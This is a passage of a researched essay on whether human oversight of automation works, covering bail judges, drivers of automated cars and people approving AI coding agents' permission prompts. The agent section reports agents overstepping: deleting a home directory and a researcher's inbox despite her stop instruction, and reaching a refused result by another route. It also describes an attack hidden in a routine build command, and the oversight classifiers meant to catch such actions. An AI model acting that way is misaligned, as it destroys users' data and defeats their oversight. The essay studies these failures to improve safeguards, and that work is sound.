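In one of the experiments, a program identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people scored 55%, and the two together scored 69%. On photographs of birds, the program again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human review adds least where the machine is better than people, and owners are most tempted to let the machine decide in those same cases.

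Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the loss may not have been stable even then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it disappeared when the analysis covered only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI (which produces text, images or code). They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The team checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and the results varied widely between experiments. People with AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of a task.

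Some recent results are more encouraging. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and people may have less to add to the much stronger models now available.

The design of the experiments may also have understated how well people can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

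When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the range of plausible values includes zero. None of these experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Still, bail judges never learn how the people they detained would have behaved, so it is hard for them to discover that their overrides are poor.

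### Whether to remove the person

Most of these studies measure average accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, so a machine that is more accurate should not necessarily decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth keeping, even if accuracy falls somewhat, when she prevents rare and very serious errors.

Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and two of them are disasters, each as harmful as 500 ordinary errors. The total harm is 98 + 1,000, or 1,098 units. A reviewer stops one of the disasters but adds 200 ordinary errors by rejecting right outputs. Accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, but total harm falls to 298 + 500, or 798 units. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, she would appear to have made the results worse. The experiment would probably not include a disaster, since a random sample of 500 decisions would have only about a 10%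 chance of containing one.

This argument works only if the reviewer actually stops disasters, and the evidence on rare targets gives reason to doubt that. The bail study is one of the few that looked beyond the average. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only arrests for new violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the program. This is fairly strong evidence that the judges weren't making up for many small mistakes with a few large successes. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers used the lowest available cost within each category of crime. For example, they applied the cost of an assault to all crimes against persons, including murder, so the worst outcomes counted for much less than they should in a test of this argument.

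These comparisons also assume that the machine is working normally. In Allegheny County, the program had been treating missing records as zeros, which made some children's risk scores too low, but screeners still referred many of those children for investigation. A study of a program that is working normally doesn't measure this protection, however valuable it is when the program fails.

Removing people from a decision also loses the information they have. In the radiology experiment, the AI alone scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while an ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' unaided readings scored 0.88. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar gain in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate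 than those of either alone, because the two made different errors. A person's judgement can therefore be a useful input to a calculation even if she would be bad at deciding when to override the AI.

Another possibility is to keep only the people who override well, but they are hard to identify. The bail judges' skill was fairly consistent over time, yet even three years of data gave estimates for individual judges that were too imprecise to pick out the good ones reliably. Pressing people to follow the machine may not help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

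An organisation can instead divide cases between people and the machine, or allow overrides only for reasons the machine could not have taken into account. Under the second rule, a judge could override the program because of a new threat against a witness, but not because of a missing telephone number, which the program could have considered. The rule might still block a good override if the judge could not explain her reason, and she would need enough time with each case to find out what the program had missed.

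## Whether drivers can take over in time

A driver whose car makes a mistake at motorway speed may have two or three seconds to respond. A takeover, in which a driver resumes control from an automated driving system, succeeds only if the driver can complete it in the time available. That depends on how fast the driver reacts and on whether anything prompts them to act.

### Who must watch the road

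SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. For human override, the important difference between the middle levels is who has to watch the road.

| Level | Who watches the road | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | Watch constantly and step in whenever the car makes a mistake |
| 3 | The car | Take over when the car asks |
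| 4 | The car | Nothing, within the places and conditions the system was built for |

The cars in the Mountain View and San Antonio crashes were operating at level 2, the level of most driving automation on sale today. In a level 3 car, the driver may read or watch a film until the car gives a takeover request, usually a sound, a message or a vibration. A level 2 car may also give warnings, but the driver can't rely on them.

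Most experiments have studied takeovers that begin with a request. Wang, He and colleagues argue in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) that silent failures, in which the car makes no request, are probably more common and more dangerous at level 2.

### Seconds and metres

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues divide a takeover into stages. The driver perceives a warning or a hazard, works out what it means, chooses a response, gets hands and feet back to the controls, and then steers or brakes. The researchers collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They counted from when the takeover request or hazard appeared until the driver first steered, braked or pressed a button.

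Drivers took a mean of 2.72 seconds to respond. At 120 km/h (75 mph), a car would travel about 91 metres in that time.

The average takeover times for different groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more, because each average leaves out the spread within its group. The longest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so it mostly shows that people don't hurry when they have no reason to. In experiments that compared shorter and longer deadlines, people took 1.35 seconds more on average when the deadline was longer.

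Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 44 metres. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover in the same experiment, which suggests that studies with repeated emergencies underestimate how long drivers would need on the road, where most emergencies are the driver's first.

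Touching the controls also doesn't end the danger. If a stationary object blocks the lane, the car covers a distance *vt* before the driver brakes and another *v*²/2*a* while it stops, where *t* is the takeover time, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration. Dividing by the speed gives the warning the driver needs:

warning needed = t + v / (2a)

If the car brakes hard from 120 km/h, at 7 m/s², the second term is 2.4 seconds. A driver with the average takeover time therefore needs 5.1 seconds, and one who takes five seconds to respond needs 7.4.

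Researchers have often given drivers seven seconds' warning. By the same formula, a driver who took five of those seconds to respond would still be travelling at about 48 km/h on reaching the obstacle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warnings of between 5 and 15 seconds. They stress that a minority of drivers take much longer than average to take over, so a deadline based on the mean will be too short for them. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning was on average six seconds longer than the takeover time.

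A longer warning is not always better. Drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. A car can also only warn of what it has already detected, so to give 15 seconds' warning at 120 km/h, it must detect a hazard half a kilometre ahead.

Drivers in real cars may be faster than drivers in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from one set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But these drivers were testing prototypes, so they were presumably more alert than ordinary owners.

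### When no warning comes

In experiments, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster on average with a takeover request than without one. This difference may understate the danger of a silent failure, when the driver gets no request. Researchers measure takeover time from when the hazard appears, but in a silent failure the first visible sign may be the car already doing something dangerous.

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, based a simulator scenario on test drives in a Volkswagen and a Tesla. Rules limit these systems' steering to a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², so on a bend with a radius of 190 metres they can stay in lane only up to about 86 km/h. In the simulator, the car steered itself properly for almost nine kilometres, then entered a bend of that radius too fast and drifted over the centre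 line towards an oncoming car. A warning came about a third of a second after the simulated car crossed the line, earlier than in the real cars.

Of the 32 participants, one didn't trust the system and steered through the bend by hand. None of the other 31 stayed in lane. They were not distracted, and all said that by the time the car was near the line or crossing it, they had realised they had to act, so the warning added no information. They needed between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because some had to bring their hands back to the wheel first. The oncoming car was 2.75 seconds away when the drift began. Faster reactions would have shortened the time on the wrong side of the road, but to stay in lane, a driver would have had to suspect the system before it visibly failed.

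Other experiments have found that many drivers cannot keep a car in its lane when its automation fails. Feldhütter, Härtwig and colleagues (2019), in *Effect on Mode Awareness When Changing from Conditionally to Partially Automated Driving*, studied drivers whose car changed from level 3 to level 2, and who therefore had to start watching the road again. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a review of where drivers look and why, 75% of them could not prevent a lane departure. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most manual drivers responded to hazards before they became urgent, whereas drivers using hands-off automation first responded later and closer to a collision.

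Sometimes the correct response is also unfamiliar. In Paula and colleagues' second scenario, the car braked hard for an obstacle that wasn't there, with a truck close behind. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator while a collision warning sounded, which goes against what drivers have learned. Half of the 32 participants had read about the system's limits and how to override it, but 25 of the 32 failed to cancel the braking.

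If drivers can cancel false braking by pressing the accelerator, they can also override the system when it is right. In a 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, the driver overrode the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Designers have to decide how hard or how long a driver must press to override the system, and a setting that makes false braking easier to cancel will also let more mistaken presses through.

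### What the dashboard shows

Many cars display whether they can detect the lane markings, which could give a driver some warning of a steering failure. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, tested this display in 13 production models from three manufacturers, using 39,800 seconds of driving from a collection of difficult trips. Because nobody can say for certain whether a marking was detectable in a given second, they compared the display with a second camera system on the same windscreen and with the driver's steering, using a statistical model that treats all three as imperfect evidence.

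The display showed markings as lost in an estimated 47% of the seconds when they were hard to detect, and in 16% of the others. The formula used earlier for human reviewers gives a d′ of about 0.9, so the display is rather poor at detecting when its own system is having difficulty. In half of the periods when the second camera had low confidence for at least two seconds, the display never changed. When it did change, it usually changed immediately, so waiting a little longer for a warning would hardly help a driver.

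The display stayed unchanged through 54% of these periods in Hyundais and 50% in Toyotas and Lexuses, but only 10% in Hondas. The sample included just one Honda model, but its result suggests that better reporting is technically possible.

Drivers were already steering in 78% of the seconds when the display wrongly showed no problem, mainly because the road required it. In the remaining 22%, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than it did when the display and the second camera agreed that the markings were clear. Wandering more within a lane is much less serious than crashing. The second camera may also have lost markings that the car's own system could still detect, in which case the unchanged display was correct.

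### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Inattention or misplaced hands could explain most of these failures. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tried to remove both problems with reminders that kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. In three test-track experiments, 106 people supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

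Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample that size, the true share could plausibly be between 18% and 39%. Some of them may have reasonably decided that a bag wasn't worth braking for, which wouldn't be a failure of supervision, but that can't be the explanation for anyone who hit the car.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectation that the automation would deal with the object they had seen. In the five-step account of an override, the drivers completed the first two steps but failed at the third, which is to judge that the output is wrong. The mistake is understandable because, for the first second or so, a car that will brake late behaves the same as one that will not brake at all. The ideal observer described earlier needs more evidence when errors are rare, but a driver has to wait for that evidence, and at 120 km/h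 the car travels 33 metres every second.

The drivers may instead have looked directly at the obstacle without registering it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe crashes in which this happened with a motorcycle or another car, with no automation involved. Eye-tracking can't distinguish such a driver from one who saw the obstacle and trusted the car. Either way, a camera that checks only where the driver is looking would have classified these drivers as attentive.

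### Weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 20 drivers for about a month (Reagan and colleagues, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, 2021). Drivers whose car could steer as well as control its speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Once used to the system, they were about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. In a separate MIT study of Tesla owners, drivers looked at the road less just before they switched Autopilot off than just after.

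These drivers were responding to their own experience, since someone whose car steers correctly for a month sees no benefit from holding the wheel. Parasuraman found the same pattern in people monitoring a consistently reliable machine while doing other work.

Attention reminders change drivers' behaviour, but drivers partly learn to satisfy the reminders rather than watch the road. In 2024 the IIHS reported on 14 people who set off 3,858 warnings while driving a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Over the month, drivers responded faster, and far fewer warnings escalated. But they also did more things unrelated to driving around the time of each warning, because they had learned how long they had to respond.

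The IIHS began rating the safeguards in March 2024. Its criteria included whether a system monitored both the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly its alerts escalated, and whether it slowed the car if the driver didn't respond. Of the first 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The ratings measure design, so a better score doesn't prove that a system's drivers crash less. But the San Antonio crash shows why design details matter, because the Ford's camera classified the distracted driver as attentive.

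Another approach is to keep the driver steering. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs with 24 drivers in a simulator. In shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, and the driver feels the automation's steering and corrects it. In traded control, the automation steers until the driver applies more than a slight force, then stops steering and resumes about a second after the driver lets go. On every automated trip, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning.

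Drivers felt less understood by the car when its steering conflicted with theirs. They disliked fighting the wheel, but liked gentle guidance that matched what they wanted to do. Shared control therefore involves a trade-off, because the force on the wheel that keeps the driver involved also pushes it towards the motorcyclist during a failure. The study is weak evidence on which design prevents more crashes, because George and colleagues were testing a way of measuring people's sense of control, used simple versions of both designs, and studied drivers who knew that the automation might cause collisions.

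### Takeovers on real roads

In laboratory studies, an experimenter chooses the event that starts a takeover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, instead collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary trips. They excluded those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

When drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases, usually by less than a tenth of a second. These drivers were acting on their own judgement rather than waiting for the system to switch off.

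Drivers seem to judge the car partly by comparing it with how a person would drive. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before. The model uses looming, which is the speed at which the gap is closing divided by the length of the gap. If a car is closing at 10 m/s on another 50 metres ahead, looming is 0.2 per second. For every 0.01 by which looming exceeded what the model predicted a human driver would allow, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. The measure improved predictions only slightly, but the result fits the idea that drivers object when the car doesn't behave as they expected.

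The danger often grew after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

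The time to collision can keep falling after a driver starts to brake, so a fall does not mean that the driver made things worse. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to collision is four seconds, and it keeps falling until the driver slows by more than 2.5 m/s² relative to the car ahead. The driver and the brakes take a moment to reach that deceleration. Takeover time stops at the first touch of a control, so it leaves out part of the most dangerous period. Half of these conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve.

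Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the most dangerous takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in about 30% of those, the recorded signals omitted that vehicle, picked it up late or disagreed with the video. The recordings can't show whether the car's own software made the same error, but these were plausibly silent failures that drivers caught. The data can't show what share of failures drivers catch, because they include only the failures drivers responded to. Many of the trips came from volunteers who had installed openpilot, an open-source driving system, in their cars and who probably understand such systems better than most owners.

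### When nobody took over in time

Failures that drivers don't stop are easier to find in crash investigations. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

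The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did nothing for one second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent needless emergency braking. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. In both decisions, Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

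Uber's delay reduced false alarms but left the rare real emergency to a person, as did Ford's decision that its system would not slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. Uber's operator had spent many shifts watching a car that usually needed no help, and for the last few months before the crash, she and her colleagues had each worked alone in the car.

Drivers of privately owned cars have also failed to take over in time. When the US road safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten or more. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, so most of these drivers would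 have had enough time to respond if they had been watching and expecting to take over.

The NTSB's 2026 report on Ford's hands-free system covers the San Antonio crash and a second fatal crash in Philadelphia. In March 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on a highway there and killed two people. In both crashes, the system left the driver to deal with a stopped vehicle at highway speed, the same task Victor's drivers faced on the test track. This may be the worst task to leave to a supervisor, because the car gives no sign that it won't brake.

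None of these crashes reveals how often supervision works. Nobody investigates a trip on which the driver corrected the steering and drove home.

### Cars with no supervising driver

If people supervise badly, one answer is to build cars that don't need supervision. Waymo runs level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a 2026 article in Fortune, reports the company's latest comparison, covering more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that comparison, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

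This is strong evidence that a car can be safe without a supervisor on board. It doesn't show that a supervisor would make a Waymo more dangerous, because the comparison is with people driving their own cars. It also doesn't show that a level 2 car would be safer if its driver stopped watching, because the makers of level 2 systems deliberately leave some hazards to the driver, while Waymo designed its system assuming nobody would intervene.

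The same article describes a failure that a person on board might well have prevented. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

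Almost any driver would understand that a line of police cars across the road means it is closed, and would have far longer than 2.72 seconds to respond. Human supervision seems to help most with slow, obvious failures like this one, and least when a car swerves without warning. Putting a supervisor in every car would be an expensive way to catch the slow failures, and over weeks of uneventful driving the supervisor would probably become less likely to catch even those.

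When a Waymo car encounters something its software can't resolve, it can stop or slow down and send a question to remote staff. A staff member looks through the car's cameras and answers the question or suggests a path. The car continues to control its own steering and brakes, so it remains under control if the connection is delayed.

Remote assistance works only if enough staff are free. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff answered late, and the stopped cars added to the congestion. Remote assistance also depends on the software recognising that it needs help, and a car that mistakes a closed road for an open one may never ask for it. Even when a car does ask, staff can spend a minute on a confusing junction but have no practical way to prevent a collision two seconds away.

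## Whether people catch dangerous actions by AI agents

An AI agent that shows a permission prompt before deleting a file can wait as long as the user likes, whereas a car can't pause while its driver thinks. The user still has to recognise a dangerous action among dozens or hundreds of harmless ones.

### What a permission prompt shows

An agent combines a language model with a program, the harness, that carries out the actions the model proposes. The user describes a task, and the model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a text instruction to the computer). The harness checks the proposal against its rules, then runs it, blocks it or prompts the user for approval. The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. A session can include hundreds of these rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues,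 2026).

The prompt usually shows the command. To judge it, the user needs to know what the command will do on this particular computer, whether that goes beyond the task, and whether it can be undone. The command alone may not reveal any of this. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to build a program with a component an attacker has tampered with. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but running it lets the component read the user's private login key and change their settings. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help because the abnormality isn't visible there, so the override fails at the first of its five steps.

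Sometimes a dangerous action is visible on the screen, but recognizing it takes expertise. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because a bare tilde is shell shorthand for that directory.

Other commands are dangerous only because they don't match what the user meant. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives several examples adapted from its incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Someone who saw only the agent's command, without knowing what the user wanted, would have had no reason to object in either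 case.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that included this information, but the true share is probably lower because people rarely report harm they haven't noticed.

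A request for approval also protects the user only if the harness enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, whereas a harness can block an action until the user answers.

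### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of whether people catch dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

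The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI system that checks proposed actions and can block them, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The fall resembles the vigilance decrement, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic did not publish how often testers rejected harmless commands, so it is unclear whether testers became more reluctant to object or worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

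The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the missed commands, or about 16, for a combined total of 953.

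This overlap probably arose because some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier. The testers can't have been deferring to the classifier, because they never saw its verdict. Radpour's example of a researcher and an AI assistant who rarely miss the same hazard assumed that their errors were independent, but the errors of the testers and the classifier were not.

### How much the trial shows

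The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own computers. They had no files to lose, and some may have thought that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful, but they didn't know that approvals mattered.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run longer without interruption. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but the choice of commands may have favoured the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command is dangerous whatever the user asked for. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected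 the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

Users have an advantage in those cases because they know what they meant. Someone who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) knows whether that included overwriting the code's shared history. The trial didn't test this knowledge, so its results probably understate what an attentive user could add to the classifier.

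Anthropic also measured false alarms and found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's employees. The closest figure for people is the 3% of prompts that users reject in ordinary use. Since most prompts are presumably for safe actions, users' false-alarm rate can't be much above 3%.

Suppose ten of 10,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. At these rates, people would stop one or two of the ten and reject at most about 300 harmless actions. The classifier would stop nine and block about 40 harmless actions. The comparison is rough because it combines testers with ordinary users and different versions of the classifier. A mistaken block usually does little harm, since the agent can try another way, but the prompts would also interrupt the user 10,000 times.

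### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only 1% were dangerous.

According to the same report, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This rate doesn't measure the same thing as the rate for prompts, since a user can dislike a safe plan. But the difference suggests that users will object when they see something they can judge. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted, while a prompt may show only a command.

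Agents take many actions without asking the user for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users in those sessions don't approve actions in advance, but they can still watch the agent and interrupt it.

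Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live company database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier replaces most approval prompts.

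This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or habits. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they can't establish which mode was safer overall. For example, if monitoring had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (hypothetical rates), serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking.

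Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is reasonable if people review those changes much more carefully than the testers did, but the trial provides no evidence that they would.

### What developers say they do

Surveys suggest why people approve so many requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and that this defeated the purpose of using an agent.

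People try to save their attention for requests that seem risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% with requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it doesn't help when a dangerous request looks routine and expected, as the build command with the tampered component would.

Rejecting a request doesn't always stop what the user objected to. One interviewee refused several requests while fixing a bug. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Most users want an agent to find a safe alternative, but not to reach the same forbidden result with a different command. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.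 Otherwise, a user can complete the first four steps of an override and still fail at the last, because the rejection doesn't prevent the harm.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one kind. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

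Developers who closely reviewed the code that agents wrote were not much more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace reviewing the action, because a command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code.

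Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because developers who give agents more freedom run into more incidents, and awareness itself probably doesn't make people careless. Still, the finding gives little reason to expect warnings alone to make people review prompts more closely.

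Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. Nearly half the respondents in Salerno's survey said they read requests carefully, but nobody tested whether they would catch a dangerous one.

### Rules instead of prompts

People who tire of answering prompts could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another left the decisions to an automatic reviewer. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

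The group that set rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, about 40%. It set 140 rules, four per person, so it had 35 members and faced 245 overreaching actions, of which 148 went through. Its share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than the automatic reviewer's. These differences imply that people approving each action blocked about 60% and the automatic reviewer about 54%.

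The rules failed mainly because people put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, people approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow". The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once setup was included.

It is less clear why people with rules approved more overreach than people without them. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the groups' systems differed in several ways, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences.

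The 60% for people who approved every action is far higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial. Several differences could explain this. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session, and people catch a larger share of targets when targets are common. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of everyday actions and had judged examples of each category beforehand. The studies also measured slightly different outcomes, because Yan's participants could knowingly approve an action they hadn't asked for but didn't mind.

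### Finished work that looks right

Users can also check an agent's output before using it, and this sometimes works. In a 2026 case described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, a human reviewer refused a harmful code change that an AI agent had proposed.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how reviewers miss less obvious problems. They had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more it had an obvious defect that failed the supplied checks, and in the other two it had a silent defect that passed them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

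Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example wouldn't reveal the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got with each defect.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
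|---|---|
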